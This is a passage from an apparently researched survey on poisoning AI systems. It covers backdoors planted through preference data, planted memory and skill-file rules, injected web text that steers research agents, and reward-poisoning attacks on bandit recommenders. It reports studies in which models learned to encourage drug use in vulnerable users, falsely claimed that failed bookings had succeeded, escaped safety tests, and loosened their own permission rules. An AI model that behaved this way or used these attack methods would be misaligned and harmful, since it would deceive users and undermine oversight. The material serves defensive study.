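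The results depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the four names, the first attack increased mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. The wording of the trigger could also make a large difference. Poisoning 3% of the pairs increased Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by about 6 percentage points when the trigger was a natural-sounding question, and by 97 points when it was an out-of-place word.

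Fu and colleagues also varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and found that mentions rose exponentially. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, their fitted formula is:

ln(frequency of mentions) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about four. At a 1% share the formula gives 0.25%, and at 3% it gives 4.5%. For this model and this name, the formula suggests that small amounts of poison have almost no effect and that the effect rises steeply after a few per cent. Fu and colleagues instead interpret the relationship as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

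This result doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because the dataset stayed the same size and both rose together. It does show that a few hundred examples are not always enough. The second attack used about 3,100 altered pairs for each quality it targeted. Depending on the model, triggered answers became 21% to 58% less helpful, but only 0.2% to 12% less honest. An attacker with thousands of examples could therefore succeed at one goal and fail at another.

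Newer attacks can succeed with a smaller share of poisoned pairs if the attacker selects them carefully. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that process both images and text, in which poisoned pairs are chosen based on how far they are expected to shift the model's preferences. In one test, the attack aimed to make models give misleading answers about whether food was healthy. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, it succeeded 97% of the time on one model, 87% on another and 48.5% on a third, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 95%.

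Changing the opinions a model gives in ordinary answers seems harder than planting a backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added slanted public discussions to the text from which models first learn language, so that the models would favour one of two named things. Without poison, a model with 65 million parameters favoured the chosen one 55% of the time. This rose to 58% when poison made up 0.001% of the text and to 74% at 0.1%, so a hundredfold increase in poison raised the effect about sixfold. Later training to follow instructions removed more than half of the effect in this model and over 85% in models with about a billion parameters.

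| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Hostile data | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Votes | 200 of 2,000 votes | Choosing a false statement from two | From 5% to 51% or 65% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Votes | 5,000 of 10,000 votes | Giving a poisoned open-ended answer | 16% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Votes | 200 of 2,000 votes | Writing insecure code | 60% of tasks |
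| Souly and colleagues | Documents | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Success at every model size |
| Fu and colleagues | Preference pairs | 3% of pairs | Mentioning a name after a trigger | Up by 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| *DPOison-VL* | Preference pairs | 2% of pairs | Misleading answers about food | 48.5% to 97%, depending on the model |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Public discussions | 0.1% of the text | Favouring one of two named things | From 55% to 74% in a small model, before instruction training |

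Only the experiments by Hillel and colleagues limited the attacker to what a chatbot's users can do, so their results are the most relevant to a service that trains on votes. The result with 250 documents is more useful as a warning that a large dataset doesn't by itself protect a model.

### Poison at successive stages

Developers usually tune a language model in stages, with data from different sources. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference tuning follows. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers poisoned both stages so that a trigger phrase would make a model comply with harmful requests.

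Poisoning only the fine-tuning stage left a weakened backdoor in the model. The backdoor worked right after fine-tuning, but clean preference tuning reduced its success to almost zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would have concluded that it was gone. Poisoning a small amount of the preference data as well brought the backdoor back.

On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, Sanderson and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the poison when the second stage was DPO:

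| Share of first-stage refusal examples poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

The first stage poisoned only 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 22. Combining the two kinds of poisoning had a modest benefit in this case, since an attacker could also reach 100% by poisoning 2% of the preference pairs. The combination mattered more when the developer trained a reward model and then optimised against it. Poisoning either 5% of the preference pairs or 2% of the refusal examples achieved almost nothing alone, but doing both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one.

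This makes it harder to estimate how many hostile votes a system can withstand. An operator might test a clean model and find that poisoning it takes a reassuringly large number, but a model that already contained a dormant backdoor could need far fewer. The attacker would have to reach both stages of training, perhaps by supplying example answers as a contractor and later voting as a user. The poison at both stages would also have to use the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues used different triggers, as two unconnected attackers would, each had a separate effect and the later poison dominated.

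Their experiments ran each stage once, but a system such as Composer repeats the same stage several times a day. It is untested whether small doses of poisoned feedback in successive rounds would build on one another in the same way. Voters cannot poison training in which a fixed rule scores the answers, for example by checking whether a solution is correct, because there are no votes to falsify.

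### Harm aimed at a small minority

Votes from users who aren't hostile can still teach a model harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), about five months before the GPT-4o update. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' votes with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version. Repeating the process makes the experiment more like a live service than a single round of training would.

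Some of the simulated users told the chatbot about something they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs, and upvoted it for encouraging them. Others asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see the error. The chatbot had its normal safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because those answers earned more upvotes.

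In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background details in the conversation, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else proper advice. This earned more reward than treating all users alike. The other 98% never saw the harmful behaviour, so their feedback did not correct it.

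Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the change either. With 2% of users affected, the model's scores were no different from the original model's. Detecting such a change would require conversations that resemble those of the affected users, and the operator may not know who those users are.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so it could have given a developer false confidence. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead used deception to talk users out of making them.

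The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four situations unrealistic. They found the same general problem in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o update and Meta's "Love" experiments have since shown related effects with feedback from real users. Users in general could see both changes, so we can't tell from either case whether a deployed model has learned to single out a vulnerable minority.

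An attacker might be able to cause such targeting on purpose. Their accounts could pose as a particular kind of person, such as a lonely teenager, and upvote dangerous advice. If the model learned the association, it might give that advice to real teenagers while behaving normally with the developer's testers. None of these experiments tried this with hostile accounts, but Williams and colleagues warn that users could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only with people who match their own profile. They mention a chatbot's memory as one way the model could recognise such people.

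## Lasting change through memory, skill files and web pages

Text that a system rereads before it acts, such as saved preferences, an agent's own instructions or web pages, can change its behaviour without any training. Hostile votes and documents, by contrast, have no effect until a developer trains on them.

Private drift affects only one user, because the changed text is in that user's own memory, while shared drift affects everyone whose system reads the same text. An attacker may be able to steer a thousand people's assistants by planting text once in a shared file or on a popular web page. Doing so through private memories would require planting it a thousand times.

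| Where the text is | How soon it takes effect | How long it lasts | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's memory | By the next conversation | Until someone removes or overwrites it | That user |
| A memory shared by several users | By the next task that retrieves it | Until someone removes or overwrites it | Everyone who shares the memory |
| A skill file | After a run of about six to eight hours in one experiment | Until someone removes the rule | Everyone whose agent uses the file |
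| A public web page | Within 24 hours in one live test | As long as searches return the altered page | Anyone whose question leads to that page |
| Text used to train a new model | When the developer releases that model | As long as the model is in use, though later training can weaken the effect | All of the model's users |

### Ordinary conversations that loosen an agent's rules

Private drift doesn't require an attacker. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an agent that keeps notes about its user and instructions for itself in text files, which it edits as it works. If a user in a hurry tells the agent to send one message without asking first, and the agent records this as a general preference, it may stop asking before it sends anything.

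The researchers had a language model write 70 everyday conversations in English and Chinese, each with 24 turns and no attack. The conversations covered five kinds of assistance and seven patterns of interaction, such as gradually eroding the agent's habit of asking for confirmation. The researchers also made 280 versions, each with one planted instruction, for example in the text of a web page. They ran all 350 conversations three times on each of four models and reset the agent's files after each one.

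They then scored the changes to the files. Each changed file received a severity from 0 to 3 for weaker permission rules, for wider use of tools and for unchecked autonomy:

file score = weight × (permission + tools + autonomy) / 3

The weight was 3 for the agent's main memory and instructions, 2 for files about its identity and its user, and 1 for short-term notes. The Harm Score is the sum over all changed files. If a conversation changed only the main memory, with severities of 2, 2 and 1, it would score 5.

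The routine conversations scored an average of 3.90 with Grok 4.20, 4.52 with Kimi K2.5, 5.47 with GPT-5.4 and 6.66 with MiniMax M2.7. These scores mean that a typical conversation left behind about as much risky text as the edit in the example. Planted instructions made surprisingly little difference. Four kinds were tested on four models, and the conversations with an attack scored lower than the routine ones in six of the 16 comparisons.

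The Harm Score measures only what the agent wrote down, so it doesn't cover what the agent later did. Seven people checked 40 of the edits. The score caught 87% of the edits that most reviewers considered risky, but it also often flagged edits they considered minor. The conversations were also designed around patterns likely to cause trouble. Another 50 conversations, based on real people's chats with other chatbots, scored lower, although all four models still made some risky edits. Twenty-four ordinary turns can be enough to loosen an agent's rules, but it is unclear how often this happens to real users.

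Xu and colleagues also tested a defence in which other models read every change to the files after a conversation and undo the risky ones. The best version cut the average score to 0.14 or less on every model, for less than half a cent per conversation. But it also undid 49% to 61% of the harmless changes, so the agent would lose much of what its user wanted it to remember. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead, though people who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

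### Companies that plant preferences in assistants' memories

Some companies already try to cause private drift. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links in email traffic. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes the buttons easy to add.

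In the formula T = D / h + W, the dose D is a single click and the wait W is close to zero. If the assistant saves the instruction, it can affect the user's next conversation and remain in memory weeks later. Most assistants let users inspect and delete saved memories, but users first have to suspect that something is wrong. The operator may not notice either, because a test on a new account starts with an empty memory.

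Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Companies are clearly trying this, but it is not known how many people have received different recommendations as a result.

Private drift can also occur in a model's weights. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that updating the weights within a single conversation can weaken the model's refusals in under a dozen turns, although the change ends with the session.

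### When users share a memory

Agents can learn faster if they pool what they learn from different users, but pooling can also spread drift from one user to others. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes sharing lessons about how to do a task while keeping each user's preferences separate. If the software sorts the entries correctly, this should stop one person's "send without asking" preference from becoming everyone's default. A false lesson about how to do a task could presumably still enter the shared pool.

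*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that corrupt text in a shared memory can spread faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain it, because every agent trusts the memory. It does not report a measured speed. Another review, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), describes a simulation of up to a million agents in which one agent received an input that made it break its safety rules, and the input then spread to other agents through their conversations.

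The same review describes tests in which keeping each user's entries separate, or checking who owned an entry before using it, stopped a shared memory from revealing one user's information to another. The tests were about privacy, but the same safeguards should also prevent one user's planted text from steering another user's agent. However, they also stop users from benefiting from one another's experience.

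### A planted rule in a skill file

A skill file contains instructions that an agent reads before it does a certain kind of task. Some systems improve these files automatically from experience. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared hostile text in the current session, in memory and in skills, and found that agents were most vulnerable overall to hostile text in skills.

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, traced how a hostile rule can get into such a file. They used SkillOpt, a program that rewrites a skill file without changing the model's weights. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the program grades the results against reference answers. A model then proposes edits to the file based on the failures. The program merges similar edits, ranks them and keeps only a few. It tests the revised file on a separate set of tasks and adopts it only if the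 score improves.

The attackers couldn't edit the file or the program, but they could contribute tasks and reference answers. Their access was more like contributing to a shared dataset than voting on a chatbot's replies. They added a marker to some questions and supplied a phrase of their own as the "correct" answer. The agent kept failing these questions, so the program kept searching for a rule that would fix the failures.

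When the tasks were short factual questions, the hostile rule remained through every stage in all three runs. The attackers had poisoned 120 of the 400 training questions. With the finished file, the agent gave their phrase on all 200 test questions that contained the marker and on none of the 200 that didn't. In the one run that had a clean file for comparison, the agent answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly with the poisoned file and 171 with the clean one. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have had little reason to suspect poisoning.

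The attack failed in all three runs on spreadsheet-editing tasks. The model that proposed the edits identified the marker but left out the exact details the attack needed, because its instructions called for general lessons. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the limit on the number of edits still removed the rule in two of the three runs. Neither obstacle was intended as a defence, and the two kinds of task used different settings, so the results don't show that spreadsheet agents are safer in general.

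The trial before adoption protects less than it appears to, because the program accepts or rejects all the edits in a revised file together. An attacker's rule that has no effect on ordinary questions can be accepted alongside a useful edit that raises the score. Testing each edit separately might expose a rule that contributes nothing, but Koh and colleagues did not test that defence.

Chance also affected how many poisoned questions the attack needed. In smaller runs, five poisoned questions out of 50 were enough once, while 20 out of 200 failed. Every run with at least 20% of the questions poisoned succeeded. The three main runs took between 5.6 and 8.3 hours, not much longer than the shortest update period reported for Composer. The damage was far easier to repair than damage to a model's weights. When the researchers deleted the rule in one run, the agent stopped giving the attackers'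 phrase and answered ordinary questions just as accurately.

### Thirteen words on a web page

AI search tools read web pages when a user asks a question, much as Grok reads posts on X. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that as few as 13 words of user-written text were often enough to manipulate the three open-source research agents they tested. In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported this finding as applying to the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which the study did not test.

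A research agent turns a question into many web searches and writes a report from the results. Zhang and colleagues gave such agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as finding a restaurant or cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, especially Reddit. The same pages also kept coming up, and one agent retrieved the same product-comparison video for 11 different questions. An attacker therefore only has to find a page that searches on the topic often return, without predicting a user's exact question.

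The researchers did not alter any real websites. Their program intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the short extract from one page, promoting an invented product or business. Depending on the agent, that page came up for 57% to 76% of questions. When it did, the report mentioned the invention 38% to 51% of the time. The second range is the one usually quoted, but the chance that a question leads to the false recommendation is the product of the two rates:

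chance of a mention = chance that the page comes up × chance of a mention if it does

For the agent Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%. Across the three agents, it ranged from 22% to 37%. The agents were also much more likely to recommend an invented roadside-assistance service than an invented cryptocurrency.

The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads, and the added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. Between 18% and 31% of all reports then mentioned the invention.

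These rates may not apply to current commercial products, because all three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Products also differ in how often they cite user-written sites, which supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. The simulation did not model whether a search engine would pick up the new text or whether moderators would leave it in place.

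A journalist's stunt shows the timing more clearly. In February 2026, Thomas Germain of the BBC published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up contest. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini chatbot as affected. So a dose of one page was enough, and T was less than a day.

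No other page contradicted Germain on the subject he chose. Hillel and colleagues gained the same advantage by inventing animals. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival page that ranked her first, but it didn't work. Germain thought this was probably because his BBC article and several blog posts had already repeated his version, even though the BBC article said it was false. A single page may have much less effect on a subject that many people have already written about.

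Real attackers seem to use this route too. After a draft of the study by Zhang and colleagues became public, the moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements said that people were already posting text to manipulate AI answers, and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. Altering one search result per question made Co-STORM recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

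Blocking user-written sites stops the attack but also removes advice from people with useful experience. Automatic ratings of report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that these ratings capture what readers would lose. Filters that look for unnatural text would be more likely to remove genuine posts than the planted text, which was more fluent.

### The slower route through pretraining

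A comment on a web page can also affect a model's weights if a developer uses the page for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Most comments never reach pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimated how many are lost at each step along the way, using about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

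Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. The researchers replaced some of these comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the replacements, and only 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove text in other languages or of poor quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore:

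0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But most of those attempts would fail because the page takes no comments, which the attacker can see in advance. Trying only pages that take comments would reduce the number to about 6,300, assuming that every site accepted the post and that the crawler visited every page afterwards.

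The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the kind of planted text that Souly and colleagues used in their 250 documents, which is meant to make a model produce nonsense. But about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. Online advertisements were useless to an attacker because the text that crawlers save doesn't include their content.

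Despite its name, the HalfLife method measures how much text survives, not how long the process takes. Its estimates come from one openly published set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. The text has to wait for a crawl, a training run and the release of a new model, whereas Germain's page took effect in a day. Changes made through training are also harder to reverse. If a moderator deletes a comment, search tools stop finding it once their index updates, but a model that has already trained on it doesn't change.

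## What the mathematics says about speed

An experiment measures the dose for one system of one size. If the system is simple enough to analyse, mathematics can show how the dose changes as honest traffic grows. The usual starting point is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

In each round, a learner picks one option from a fixed list and observes a reward for that option alone. A news site, for example, picks a headline and records whether the reader clicks. Each option's true average reward is unknown, so the learner has to spend some rounds on options that look bad, in case the first few readers were unusual. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always picking the best option. A good learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, because it tries inferior options less and less often.

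Two simple rules achieve this. The ε-greedy rule picks an option at random with a small probability that falls over time, and otherwise picks the option with the highest average so far. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the option with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + 3σ × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. A rarely tried option gets a bonus that slowly grows until the learner tries it again.

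### Why a hijacked learner is cheap to control

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees each reward and can change it before the learner records it. The attacker wants the learner to pick an inferior target option. The paper proves that the attacker can make either rule pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, using changes whose total size grows like ln T. In this section T is the number of rounds, not the hours in the earlier formula.

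The attacker lowers the rewards of the other options and leaves the target's alone. Raising the target's rewards would require tampering in almost every round, because a successful attack makes the learner pick the target almost every time. Whenever the learner tries another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's. The learner then returns to that option only to explore, so the attacker needs to falsify rewards less and less often.

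Suppose the ε-greedy rule explores with probability 1/t in round t. The expected number of exploratory rounds by round T is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T, which is about ln T + 0.6. As T grows from a million to a billion, ln T rises from 13.8 to 20.7. With two options, the rule picks the better one in about half of the exploratory rounds, so the attacker would need only three or four more false rewards to control a thousand times as many rounds.

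In a simulation by Jun and colleagues, the two options had average rewards 0.1 apart. Under attack, the ε-greedy learner picked the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. The attacker can estimate the true averages from the rewards seen so far and leave a safety margin, so it doesn't need to know them in advance.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack on UCB that needs an even smaller total change to the rewards, about √(ln T) over T rounds. That total rises only from 3.7 at a million rounds to 4.6 at a billion. The attack makes a few very large changes early on, which push an option's average so low that the bonus can't make up the difference. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Against the ε-greedy rule, the total change must grow at least like ln T, because the rule picks options at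 random when it explores, however bad they look. The attack by Jun and colleagues is therefore close to the best possible against ε-greedy.

Both papers allow changes of any size, but a real vote or star rating has a minimum and a maximum. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, about ln T false rewards are enough to hijack any learner whose regret grows like ln T. UCB withstands attacks with substantially fewer false rewards, because it eventually tries every option at least ln(T/2) times, whatever rewards it receives. These formulas leave out constants that depend on the number of options and the gaps between them, so 13.8 is not a number of votes.

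### Learners built for hostile rewards

Some learners don't assume that each option has a fixed average reward. The best known, Exp3, picks options partly at random so that its regret stays low even if an adversary has chosen the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that an attacker who can alter the rewards can control what these learners choose too, without knowing which algorithm is in use.

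The attacker must change rewards by a much larger total, though. Against Exp3, the total over T rounds grows like √T if the target's true rewards always stay some distance above the minimum, and like T^(3/4) in general. Ignoring constants, going from a million to a billion rounds raises √T from 1,000 to about 31,600, and T^(3/4) from about 31,600 to 5.6 million. The average change per round still falls, in the general case from 3.2% of the maximum reward to 0.6%.

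These learners fail because their guarantee covers only the rewards they receive. The false rewards make the target look like the best option, so a learner with low regret will find it. The guarantee also doesn't determine how a learner chooses between equally good options. If two products are equally popular, the seller of one could get it recommended every time without lowering the site's click rate.

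### A coalition that controls only its own votes

An attacker who can rewrite other people's clicks is more like a hacker inside the company's data pipeline than like a coalition of ordinary users, who control only their own votes.

Suppose that 60% of honest users approve of one option and 50% approve of another. A coalition casts a share s of the votes on each, always voting 0 on the better option and 1 on the worse. The learner sees these averages:

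better option: 0.6 × (1 − s)

worse option: 0.5 × (1 − s) + s

The order flips when s exceeds 0.1 / 1.1, which is 1/11 or about 9%. In general the threshold is gap / (1 + gap), so flipping the order takes a coalition of about 2% when the gap is 0.02 and 23% when it is 0.3.

Below the threshold, waiting doesn't help a coalition. With 5% of the votes, the coalition moves the averages to 0.570 and 0.525, and another year of voting at the same share leaves them there. More votes only reduce the random variation around those values, which makes an accidental flip less likely.

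Waiting for more data doesn't help the operator either. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) showed in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* that if a fixed fraction of the data can come from anywhere, it leaves a bias that no amount of data can remove. They therefore define the effective gap between two options as the gap minus the possible bias in both. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) applies the same condition to averages, so the best option is identifiable if its average minus its possible bias exceeds every rival's average plus its possible bias. In the example these biases are 0.6s and 0.5s, so the condition fails once s reaches 1/11.

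Altschuler and colleagues compare medians. False answers usually move a median less than an average when the possible values cover a wide range, as salaries do. Medians help little with approval votes, because the median of a set of yes-or-no votes is the majority answer.

### Cutting off the honest votes

The 9% threshold assumes that honest users keep voting on both options. In many recommenders they don't, because people mostly rate what the system shows them. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can add fake votes within the normal range but can't alter genuine ones. Enough low votes push a rival option's average below that of the option the attacker is promoting. The learner then stops showing the rival, so honest users never see it and can't correct its average.

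Leaving out safety margins, the number of fake votes needed to bring an option down to the target's level is:

fake votes = honest votes so far × (option's average − target's average) / (target's average − lowest possible vote)

If an option has 1,000 honest votes averaging 0.6, the target averages 0.5 and the lowest possible vote is 0, the attacker needs 200 fake votes to bring the averages level. With 20 honest votes, four would be enough. But UCB would soon try such a lightly tested option again, so the attacker waits until the option has a number of votes proportional to ln T and its exploration bonus has shrunk.

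Because the honest votes have stopped, the attack can succeed with a share of all votes that shrinks toward zero. Zeng and colleagues tested it on a simulated choice between ten films, using real average ratings and targeting the least popular film. Over a million rounds, including fake votes, a UCB learner picked the target 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fake votes arrived at random times, the learner picked it 0.02% of the time. Limiting the attacker to batches of ten votes with pauses between them made no difference, so an attacker could avoid a conspicuous burst with little loss of effectiveness. The simulated learner had no filter for suspicious votes.

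If honest votes on the rejected option keep arriving at a constant rate, however, the number of fake votes an attack needs may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Users might supply these honest votes by searching for the option themselves. An operator could also keep showing every option at a low fixed rate, but users would then see some worse recommendations indefinitely, even if nobody attacked.

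In preference tuning, too, some attacks need a fixed number of examples, while others need a share of the dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed how many poisoned comparisons an attacker must add to make a model follow a chosen policy. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

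Yang, Xu and Lai studied an attacker who reverses existing labels instead. They used a simplified model trained with DPO, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. At the attacker's chosen weights, the honest data still pushes training back towards other weights. The attacker has to cancel that push, and each reversed label contributes at most 2β, where β is a constant set by the developer:

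reversed labels needed ≥ strength of the honest push / 2β

With β = 0.1 and a push of strength 100, the attacker needs at least 500 reversed labels. The push is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the honest data on the same question roughly doubles the push. A strange trigger phrase would meet almost no push, which is consistent with the nearly constant number of examples that backdoors needed in laboratory experiments.

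### How memory length sets the pace

A coalition's share determines where the averages end up, but how fast they get there depends on how much history the system keeps. Many systems give recent feedback more weight. Suppose that one updates its averages like this:

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × average of the latest batch

If the feedback changes and then stays the same, each update closes 1% of the remaining distance. After n updates, 0.99^n of the distance is left, so half is left after about 69 updates. A system that updates every five minutes, as Twitter's trending lists did, would take 5.75 hours to move halfway, and one that updates every two hours would take 5.75 days. After the attack ends, removing half of its effect takes another 69 updates with honest feedback.

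The table applies this rule to the options with 60% and 50% approval, assuming both averages start at their true values and both options keep receiving votes.

| Coalition's share of votes | Updates until the order flips | With five-minute updates | With two-hour updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | Never | Never |
| 10% | 239 | 19.9 hours | 19.9 days |
| 20% | 61 | 5.1 hours | 5.1 days |
| 50% | 20 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 days |

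Doubling a coalition's share from 10% to 20% cuts the time by about three-quarters, because a coalition just above the threshold has to wait until its votes have replaced nearly all of the old average.

A system that weights all past votes equally gets harder to move as it ages. With 1,000 batches of honest history, a coalition with 20% of the votes would need 834 more batches of the same size to flip the order. That would take about three days if batches arrived every five minutes, or about ten weeks if they arrived every two hours. But such a system would be just as slow to respond to a real change in taste.

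### Learners that limit the damage

A few false rewards can make an ordinary bandit learner abandon the best option. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents BARBAR, an algorithm designed so that its performance declines only gradually as false rewards increase. In each successive period, BARBAR picks options at random, choosing those that look bad less often but never dropping any. It then estimates each option's average reward from that period alone, so earlier false rewards drop out of the estimate.

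Regret under this kind of learner is at most the ordinary regret plus a multiple of C, the total size of the false rewards. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) reports that earlier guarantees multiplied C by a term that depended on the number of rounds. The new bound protects well against a limited attack, such as 1,000 false votes in a million rounds. It protects much less against a coalition with a constant 10% of the votes, because C and the permitted regret then grow with the traffic. No learner that relies only on the rewards it sees can avoid regret proportional to C.

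BARBAR's guarantee also assumes that the attacker commits to the false rewards before seeing which option the learner picks, but real users see a recommendation before they vote on it. The order matters because some learners correct for uneven exposure by dividing each reward by the probability of picking that option, so one false reward for an option with a 1% probability counts as a hundred.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this amplification. It keeps regret to about √(dT ln K) + dC for K options described by d features, and its dependence on C is essentially the best possible. But the algorithm requires the total C in advance, and an operator usually can't know how many false votes an attacker will cast.

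### Checking a few rewards

An operator can do better by checking some of the rewards. Rangi and colleagues assume that the learner can sometimes obtain a reward that the attacker can't alter. In their simplest method, the learner verifies every reward while it explores, then commits to the option that did best. It ignores all later rewards, so falsifying them doesn't change its choice.

The number of checks needed is about a constant times ln T divided by the square of the gap, where T is the number of rounds. With a gap of 0.1, that is 1,380 times the constant for a million rounds and 2,070 times the constant for a billion. Rangi and colleagues also proved that the number of checks can't grow much more slowly than ln T for the learner to recover its normal performance against every attack.

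A fixed budget of B checks can't fully protect against an attacker with unlimited false rewards. In the worst case, regret is at least proportional to T × √(K / B), so the operator would need four times as many checks to halve this minimum.

A real service might get its trusted rewards from paid testers or customers whose identity the company has confirmed. But testers' tastes can differ from the public's, and committing permanently to one option makes sense only if tastes don't change. A music service would have to repeat the checks as new songs came out.

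### Recommenders with a certificate

A different defence limits how many fake accounts can affect recommendations, whatever ratings they give. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds many separate recommenders, each from a random sample of users. Each recommends a few items to the users in its sample, and PORE shows a user the items recommended most often. The samples are small, so many contain no fake accounts.

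Suppose a service has 6,040 genuine users, as in one of the film datasets, and each sample contains 200 accounts. With ten fake accounts, about 71% of the samples contain none. With 100, the figure falls to about 4%, and the majority is much easier to corrupt.

PORE calculates a certificate for each user from how often the separate recommenders agree. The certificate might guarantee, for example, that at least six of the user's ten usual recommendations will remain under any possible attack that uses no more than a given number of fake accounts. Without an attack, PORE's recommendations were about as accurate as those of an ordinary recommender.

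The certificate covers attacks that try to make the recommendations worse in general. A seller who wants to promote one product needs only one place on the list, and could take it even if the other nine were certified. Calculating the certificate also requires clean data, and a live service may already have fake accounts. The need to train many recommenders could also be an obstacle for a service that updates every few minutes.

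### When reward poisoning can't succeed cheaply

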